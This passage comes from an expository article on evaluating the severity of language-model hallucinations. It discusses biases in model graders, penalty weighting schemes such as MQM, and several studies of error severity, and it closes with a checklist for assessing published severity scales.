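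Kanaan and colleagues found that a text's form also affects its credibility grade. Their grader, GPT-4o mini, accepted 90% of third-person reports but only 45% of instructions to the reader on the same topics and events. Quotations and names made less difference. Three models rated credible news 2.1 to 2.4 points higher than known false claims on a seven-point scale, and removing quotations, attributions and the names of American politicians from the claims barely changed the gap.

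Older models also gave little weight to references. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-4 pairs of web passages that disagreed on questions like whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Adding references or a neutral tone to a passage did not make the models more likely to adopt its answer, and sometimes made them less likely to. Adding a line saying that the passage was about the question made them considerably more likely to. When asked directly how convincing a passage was, the models gave ratings that barely matched which passages had swayed their answers, so a grader's own account of what influenced it is weak evidence.

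More recent work on graders gives a mixed answer about fake references. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added different cues to answers to 4,500 questions and had seven models score the results from 1 to 10. These are the average changes for one of them, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Cue added to the answer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| A plausible academic citation | +0.02 |
| A statement that the answer had been carefully revised | +0.78 |
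| A note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful | −1.56 |

The citations neither raised nor lowered the answers' scores. The lack of an increase counts against the idea that graders always favour references. But a language model wrote the citations to look plausible, so many of them were probably invented, and a grader looking for fabrications should have marked those answers down. Across the seven graders, negative cues lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points on average, while positive cues had much smaller effects.

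Other graders do respond to claims of authority. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred answers labelled as coming from an expert, then a human, then a language model, then an unknown source.

The evidence on confident style is weaker. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes Llama models giving very low scores to sensible but tentative interview answers. One candidate's answer about feedback was "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow". The paper attributes the low score to the words "I try to", but the grader's stated reason was a lack of detail, and the answer is vague. A fair test would compare it with an equally vague answer in firmer words.

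None of these experiments measured how devices change the severity grade of a known falsehood, so anyone using a model grader would need to test that directly.

### Checks before relying on the grades

The most useful check is to grade the same falsehood with and without its devices. The rubric should determine the right result in advance, because some devices are themselves inventions. Take the sentence "The council closed the library to save money", which is grade 3 by extent of invention, and a casual reader:

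| Words added | Extent of invention | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "clearly" | Stays at 3 | Stays the same |
| "possibly" | Stays at 3 | Stays the same |
| "according to a council report" (there is none) | Rises to 4 | Stays about the same |

Each version should go to the grader several times, in separate conversations, so that variation between runs isn't mistaken for an effect of the wording. The test also needs many sentences. Suppose that adding "clearly" to 40 false sentences raises the grade of 14, lowers the grade of 4 and leaves 22 unchanged. If the word made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, so the grader is probably responding to tone.

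A grader that gives everything the same grade would pass the tests with "clearly" and "possibly", so the tests should also include changes that ought to affect the grade. For the altered library vote, the consequence grade should rise from none to major when the prompt replaces the casual reader with the lawyer and adds the two-thirds rule.

Experts should then grade a sample without seeing the model's grades. The sample has to include errors the model graded minor, because any severe errors it missed will be among them. Suppose a model grades 100 errors severe and 900 minor. Experts confirm 80 of the severe ones, then check 100 of the minor ones and find that 3 are severe. That suggests about 27 severe errors among the 900, so the model caught 80 of about 107 severe errors, or roughly 75%.

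The sample should also contain accurate sentences, to show how often the grader marks them as faulty. A useful baseline for the grader's agreement with experts is the agreement of a program that always gives the most common grade. The grader in *MHSafeEval* did not beat this baseline against expert A. Running a second model from a different developer will show which grades depend on the choice of grader, although two models can still make the same mistake.

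Before grading, researchers should remove labels such as "written by an expert" and the name of the model that wrote the text. They should publish the grader's exact version and prompt with the results. If the developer replaces that version, researchers should run the expert sample through the new one before comparing its grades with the old ones.

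## Testing whether a severity scale adds anything to a count of errors

Grading errors by severity takes more work than counting them, so it is worthwhile only if the grades could change a decision, such as which of two systems to buy. That can happen when the system with fewer errors overall makes more of the serious ones.

### Turning grades into a score

Suppose two systems summarise the same council reports. System A makes 10 minor errors and 1 major one, while system B makes 4 minor errors and 3 major ones. B has fewer errors, 7 against 11. To take severity into account, an evaluator can give each grade a *weight*, a number of penalty points, and add up the points. If a minor error costs 1 point, the totals depend on what a major error costs:

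| Weight of a major error | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a plain count) | 11 | 7 | B |
| 3 | 13 | 13 | Tie |
| 5 | 15 | 19 | A |
| 10 | 20 | 34 | A |

B has six fewer minor errors and two more major ones, so the systems tie when a major error counts as much as 6 ÷ 2 = 3 minor ones. At any higher weight, A is better. Evaluators should publish this crossover weight so that readers can decide whether a major error is worse than three minor ones. If one system has fewer errors of both grades, grading can't change the ranking.

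The best-known weights come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for marking errors in translations by type and severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators apply it to English–German and Chinese–English translations. An error was major if it could confuse or mislead the reader, which is a lower bar than the one Asgari and colleagues set for clinical notes, where a major error could change a patient's care. These were the weights:

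| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Neutral (a matter of taste) | 0 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Passage too garbled for anyone to mark its separate errors | 25 |

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart, not because they had found that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one.

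*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) provides some further support for the number. Annotators marked the minor and major errors in a passage and then gave the whole passage a score from 0 to 100. The weight that best matched these overall scores was 4.8. However, the annotators could see their own marks while scoring, which probably brought the two measures closer together. The overall scores also agreed better with an earlier expert ranking of the systems than the weighted errors did.

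Other organisations use different weights. The older MQM guidelines recommended 1 for a minor error, 10 for a major one and 100 for a critical one. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, a glossary page from the translation software company Localazy, lists 1, 5 and 25, or automatic failure for a critical error. *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, sets penalties of 50, 150 and 1,500, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30. Systems A and B would tie on that ratio, so two established schemes give different results on whether A is better.

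The schemes differ most in how they treat critical errors, the grade most relevant to dangerous fabrications. Freitag and colleagues left this grade out because what counts as critical depends on how the text is used, and they expected annotators to disagree about it. That is reasonable for general translation, but a hospital would want to separate a false statement that a patient has no drug allergies from an ordinary misleading sentence. The hospital could treat any critical error as an automatic failure, so that it would not have to decide how many minor errors are as serious as one that could kill a patient.

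Text length also affects the total. Kocmi and colleagues point out that repeating a passage with two major errors doubles its penalty from 10 to 20, although the translation is no worse. Freitag and colleagues limited annotators to five errors per passage, so a passage with eight major errors gets the same score as one with five. The Directorate-General for Translation instead divides the penalty by the number of characters. If all types of error count equally, one critical error in a sample of 1,500 characters lowers the mark from 100 to 0. In a sample of 15,000 characters, the same error lowers it only to 90. A longer document does not make a false sentence any safer for a reader who relies on it, so critical errors need a separate count.

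### When weights make little difference

A weighted score can produce almost the same ranking as a simpler one. Freitag and colleagues ranked ten sets of translations for each language pair, and major errors alone gave nearly the same order as the full score. Minor errors were a poor guide to the overall ranking. In the Chinese–English test, one of the two human translations came second overall but last on minor errors.

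Sometimes even distinguishing serious errors from trivial ones adds little. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a 150-item test on building rules. Life-safety items had a weight of 3, compliance items 2 and general items 1, for a total weight of 386. If every error had been on a life-safety item, weighting would have increased the error rate by about 17% (3 × 150/386 = 1.166). The actual increase averaged about 4%.

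The errors were therefore spread almost evenly across the three kinds of item. In 87 of the 95 runs with full records, the difference between the weighted and unweighted rates could have been due to chance. A 4% change could mean either that severity barely mattered or that the weights were too close together to show it, so it is useful to calculate the largest possible effect.

### Models with the same error rate

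A more direct test is to find models with the same error rate and see whether their errors are equally severe. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, did this with 21 models whose weights anyone can download (here "weights" means a model's internal numbers, not penalty points). Other language models graded each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for the worst fabrications, in steps of half a point. Wang then summarised each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

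log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − bm

Here N(M ≥ m) is the number of errors of severity m or higher, and a reflects the total number of errors. A low b means that severe errors are common compared with milder ones.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6% of the questions wrongly, so an error count would not distinguish them, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. In the upper part of the scale, moving up one full grade therefore leaves about one in 4.5 of DeepSeek's errors and only one in 13 of Ministral's.

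Wang reports that when people did the grading, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different values of b. That number is hard to accept because people graded only 519 answers, from 15 of the models, and 15 models form only 105 pairs. The count from language models' grades, 31 pairs, is safer to cite.

Even the 31 pairs depend on the details of the scale. Wang tested whether the models would keep their order if the nine levels were reduced to seven or five, having set a rank correlation of 0.85 as the pass mark. The correlation was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five. A simpler measure, the share of errors graded 3 or higher, was also almost unrelated to b across the models. Wang's results suggest that models with equal error rates can differ in the severity of their errors, but the results don't reliably show which model is worse.

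Wang also tested whether common, mild errors could predict rare, severe ones, which would make grading less necessary. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict its number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions put the models in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.44, but were within a factor of 1.5 of the true number for only 4 of the 21 models. They were too low for 17 models, so counting mild errors on easy questions is a poor substitute for looking for severe errors on hard ones.

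### Five models and 100 orthodontic questions

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, compared how common hallucinations were with how serious they were in answers to orthodontics questions. They asked five models 100 questions each, for a total of 500 responses.

Forty-five of the questions had a false premise. Twenty asked directly about something that does not exist, and 25 hid an invented detail, such as a made-up bracket system, in a realistic clinical question. No detailed description of an invented treatment can be correct, so the test has an unusually firm standard for judging answers.

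The scheme has seven categories. Allaf and Ozcan assigned six of them to three tiers, according to what a clinician might do after reading the response:

| Tier | What it contains | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Invented treatment protocols, outdated clinical claims, wrong numbers | A different treatment decision |
| Operational | Invented appliances | Wasted time or money |
| Epistemic | Unverified citations, discoveries credited to the wrong person or study | Difficulty checking the answer |

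The two authors, both orthodontists, analysed the seventh category, a lack of hedging, separately because it describes wording rather than content. Numbers without a source needed a human decision, so the authors examined all 53 responses that a program had flagged for such numbers. They found a wrong number in only nine and put those nine in the clinical tier.

At least one hallucination appeared in 449 responses (89.8%), but only 65 (13.0%) were in the clinical tier. The operational tier had 98 responses and the epistemic tier had 420. Some responses were in more than one tier.

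| Model | Any hallucination | Clinical tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% |

The first column mostly reflects how many citations each model gives and how often they fail. A response counted as a hallucination if it had even one unverified citation, and Llama averaged 10.8 citations per response while Claude averaged 3.0. If every citation had a 16% chance of failing, roughly Claude's rate, about 40% of responses with three citations would contain a bad one, compared with about 85% of responses with eleven. Llama's citations also failed more often, with 48.9% matching no record.

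Seventy-eight responses were counted as hallucinations only because the checking software's database request had failed, so nobody knew whether the citation existed. Without those responses, prevalence falls to 74.2%, and the gap between prevalence and the clinical tier shrinks from about sevenfold to less than sixfold.

### What the smaller gap between models means

The best and worst models differ by 27 percentage points in their rate of any hallucination, but by only 6 in the clinical tier. The two measures rank the models in almost the same order, although Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the rankings differ. Only DeepSeek and GPT-4o change places, and their rates of any hallucination were one point apart. A clinic that wanted the model with the lowest rate would choose Claude on either measure.

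The drop from 27 points to 6 is also partly due to the lower rates, since rates near 13% leave less room for large differences. The relative gap grows, with Llama having 37% more responses with a hallucination than Claude but 60% more in the clinical tier. The severity tiers greatly change the estimate of how often an answer could affect treatment, but this study gives little reason to think they change which model to choose.

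The smaller gap is also uncertain. Llama gave a clinically consequential answer to six questions on which Claude did not, and the reverse never happened. If the two models were equally prone to such errors, a split that one-sided would occur about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶). But five models form ten pairs, and one pair in ten can easily look unusual by chance. After correction for the ten comparisons, no pair of models differed significantly.

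That doesn't show that the models are equally safe. With 100 questions, the study had only a 56% chance of detecting a real difference of 6 points. Allaf and Ozcan estimate that they would have needed about 130 questions for an 80% chance.

They also tried six definitions of the clinical tier, from the narrowest to the broadest:

| What counts as clinical | Share of responses | Prevalence divided by this share | p-value for differences between models |
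|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocols only | 11.4% | 7.9 | 0.051 |
| Plus outdated claims | 11.6% | 7.7 | 0.219 |
| Plus wrong numbers (the reported definition) | 13.0% | 6.9 | 0.040 |
| Plus invented appliances | 24.8% | 3.6 | below 0.001 |
| Plus all numbers without a source | 33.0% | 2.7 | below 0.001 |
| Everything except citation errors alone | 43.6% | 2.1 | below 0.001 |

The finding that prevalence is at least twice the clinical rate is solid because it holds under every definition, but the comparison between models is much less solid. The second definition adds a single response to the first, which raises the p-value (the probability of differences at least this large if the models were really equal) from 0.051 to 0.219. Adding invented appliances makes the differences between models clear. A clinician could reasonably want to include them, because planning treatment around a device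 that doesn't exist is a clinical mistake.

The authors defined the tiers themselves, and no outside clinician rated the individual responses. The clinical tier would include both harmless and dangerous remarks about an invented protocol. The 13.0% is therefore the share of responses with certain types of error, and the share that would mislead a clinician could be higher or lower.

### Severe errors and false premises

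Clinically consequential errors appeared in 60 of the 225 responses to false-premise questions (26.7%) and in only 5 of the 275 responses to other questions (1.8%). The rate differed little between obvious and hidden premises. It was 29.0% when the question was directly about the invented thing and 24.8% when a realistic question contained the invented detail.

Most of the contrast comes from the coding rules, as Allaf and Ozcan acknowledge. A response could count as an invented protocol only if the question had a false premise, so a protocol made up in answer to a genuine question would not have counted. Invented protocols account for 57 of the 65 responses in the clinical tier, so most of that tier could not have come from genuine questions.

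The published counts allow a fairer comparison, limited to outdated claims and wrong numbers, which could occur on any question. These errors appeared in 5 of the 225 responses to false-premise questions (2.2%) and 5 of the 275 others (1.8%). The contrast disappears, although ten responses are too few to rule out a real effect.

The differences between topics have the same problem. In questions about skull measurements and the mechanics of moving teeth, 70% of the responses to false premises were in the clinical tier, compared with none in questions about cases and landmark studies. Six of the eight invented things in the first group were protocols, concepts or equations, which the rules put in the clinical tier. All eight in the second group were citations, people or trials, which the rules put in the epistemic tier. Different rules would have produced a different pattern from the same responses.

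False premises may still lead to more severe fabrications, since a question about a made-up treatment prompts the model to describe it. To test this, researchers could write two versions of each question. For example, one version could ask what the mayor said about the closure of the Elm Street library, and the other what Councillor Pruitt said about it. People who did not know the purpose of the study would check both sets of answers for every kind of fabrication.

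### Circular definitions

The coding rules also created a false finding about hedges. Among responses to false-premise questions, 59 of the 175 without a hedge (34%) were in the clinical tier, compared with 1 of the 50 with a hedge (2%). A clinician might conclude that hedged answers are much safer.

A response counted as an invented protocol only if it contained none of 36 hedging phrases, which kept most hedged responses out of the clinical tier. Allaf and Ozcan noticed this and withdrew hedging as a warning sign. If severity grades already depend on a lack of hedging, nobody can use them to test whether unhedged errors are more severe.

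A fair test has to use errors whose definition doesn't mention hedging. Seven wrong numbers met that condition. They appeared in 1 of the 57 hedged responses (1.8%) and 6 of the 443 unhedged ones (1.4%). These rates show no relationship between hedging and wrong numbers, but seven errors were too few to detect a modest one.

The hedging rule also affected the comparison between models. To count as an invented protocol, a response had to contain no hedge, answer a question of the right kind, and be at least 500 characters long. Sixty-five responses met the last two conditions, which is the number expected if five models each answered 13 such questions at length. If they did, the models differed on invented protocols only in whether they hedged. Allaf and Ozcan's reanalysis is consistent with this explanation. When they ignored hedges, the clinical tier rose only from 13.0% to 14.4% of responses,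 but the p-value for differences between models rose from 0.040 to 0.406.

The same problem can arise with any feature used in a definition. Wang reports that 39% of high-severity errors are fabrications, while most low-severity errors are failures to recall a fact correctly. But the rubric defines the top grades, 3.5 and 4, as fabrication, so part of this result follows from the rubric itself.

Pelgrom and Grahn (2025), in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, sorted the mistakes that two models made when reading receipts. One category covered answers that were mostly right but badly presented, such as a misspelt name. These answers were all more than 60% similar to the correct text. Pelgrom and Grahn acknowledge that this follows partly from the definition, since an answer had to be nearly right to be in the category. The 60% cut-off is useful for sorting mistakes automatically,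 but it is not independent evidence that the categories are real.

Keeping the record of credibility devices separate from the severity grade avoids this problem.

### Altering a text by a known amount

Another test is to make changes of known size to an accurate text and see whether the grades rise with the size of the change. An accurate paraphrase of the library source should get no severity grade, and the grades for extent of invention should rise from the altered vote to the weeping teacher.

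Consequence grades for the lawyer should not rise in that order, because the altered vote does the most damage. If the grades do rise that way, the annotator is probably grading how much the model invented.

Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori (2025), in *SciHallu*, built a collection of 62,596 paragraphs that could support such a test. They took paragraphs from research papers published between 2018 and 2021, before most people used language models for writing, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one. Some rewrites kept the meaning, while others introduced false content at the level of words, sentences or the whole paragraph, with low, medium or high distortion.

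A computed measure of similarity to the original fell as the requested level of distortion increased, and it fell most for changes to whole paragraphs. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini broadly followed its instructions, but it doesn't validate a severity scale, because nobody graded how severe the changes were. The human reviewers checked whether each alteration was of the right type, not its level of distortion. There was also no limit on the number of changes, so "high distortion" is an instruction to the model rather than a measured amount.

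The comparison between false and accurate rewrites is also partly circular. GPT-4o-mini wrote five versions of each paragraph, and a program selected one based partly on low similarity to the original for the false set and high similarity for the accurate set.

Similarity to the original text is a poor measure of severity, because adding or removing a "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving nearly every other word in place. A severity test therefore needs both small changes that do great harm and large changes that are harmless.

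Hossain and colleagues also asked six fairly small models to detect the alterations. The most accurate, Phi-4, recognised as false 81.8% of the paragraphs with altered words, 86.2% of those with altered sentences and 87.4% of those altered throughout. But when the models had to name the size of the alteration, none correctly labelled more than 2.4% of the paragraphs with altered words. A model may therefore be able to tell that a text contains something false but not how much of it is false, so a model used to grade the extent of invention needs to be tested on each ability separately.

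### Comparing grades with readers' experience

Severity grades should also have some connection with what happens to readers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* offers a way to record readers' impressions. Its questionnaire has ten statements, one favourable and one unfavourable for each of five aspects of a model's answers. Readers rate each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score for an aspect is:

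s = (p − n)/4

Here p is the rating of the favourable statement and n is the rating of the unfavourable one. If someone agrees that the response was factually reliable (+1) and strongly disagrees that the model often made things up (−2), the accuracy score is 0.75. Scores run from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

The developers tested the questionnaire in October and November 2025 with 193 adults who did not work in AI development. Each participant used two of five chatbots for 15 minutes apiece, which gave 386 sets of ratings. Participants had to ask each chatbot at least three questions whose answers they could check and at least three trick questions, many of which had a false premise.

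| Aspect | Average score |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.34 |
| Logical coherence | 0.31 |
| Response to correction | 0.29 |
| Reliability of sources | 0.18 |
| Absence of deceptive presentation | 0.09 |

Participants agreed in 43.8% of the ratings that the chatbot had presented false information in a confident and misleading way, but in only 22.8% that it had often produced false information. Readers apparently judge how often a model is wrong separately from how misleading its errors are.

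People answered the questionnaire's ten statements consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and nobody has yet compared the scores with the errors the chatbots made. The developers propose to do this by having experts fact-check at least 200 recorded conversations. If the correlation between the overall score and factual accuracy is below 0.20, they say the questionnaire should be renamed or restructured.

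Even a validated questionnaire would miss falsehoods that readers don't notice. A reader who believes in the weeping teacher may give output (d) an excellent score. A weak relationship between severity grades and readers' scores could therefore mean that the grades are wrong or that readers believed the worst fabrications. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could have people rate a text before and after seeing a list of its errors. If a severe error lowers only the second score, readers had missed it the first time.

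### A checklist for a published severity scale

Readers can ask these questions about any published scale. The first five concern the scale's design, and collecting more data will not fix a flaw that these questions reveal.

1. Does the grade rest on extent of invention or on consequence? If it rests on consequence, who is the reader?
2. Do the levels all measure the same thing, and do borderline examples show where one ends and the next begins?
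3. Did someone judge each error, or did a rule assign the grade from the type of error?
4. Could every grade occur on every kind of question in the test?
5. Does the definition of a severe error leave out hedges, confident tone and anything else that the study later uses to explain severity?
6. How often did graders agree on the most severe errors, as opposed to errors in general?
7. Do the grades rise when the invention or the harm increases, and stay the same when only the wording changes?
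8. Do the results include the number of errors in each grade? A single index may hide them or, like Rawte and colleagues' index, leave the grades out.
9. Do the systems keep their order under other reasonable weights and definitions?
10. Are there enough severe errors, from enough different questions, to compare the systems?
11. Has anyone outside the research team compared the grades with expert judgement or with the effect on readers?
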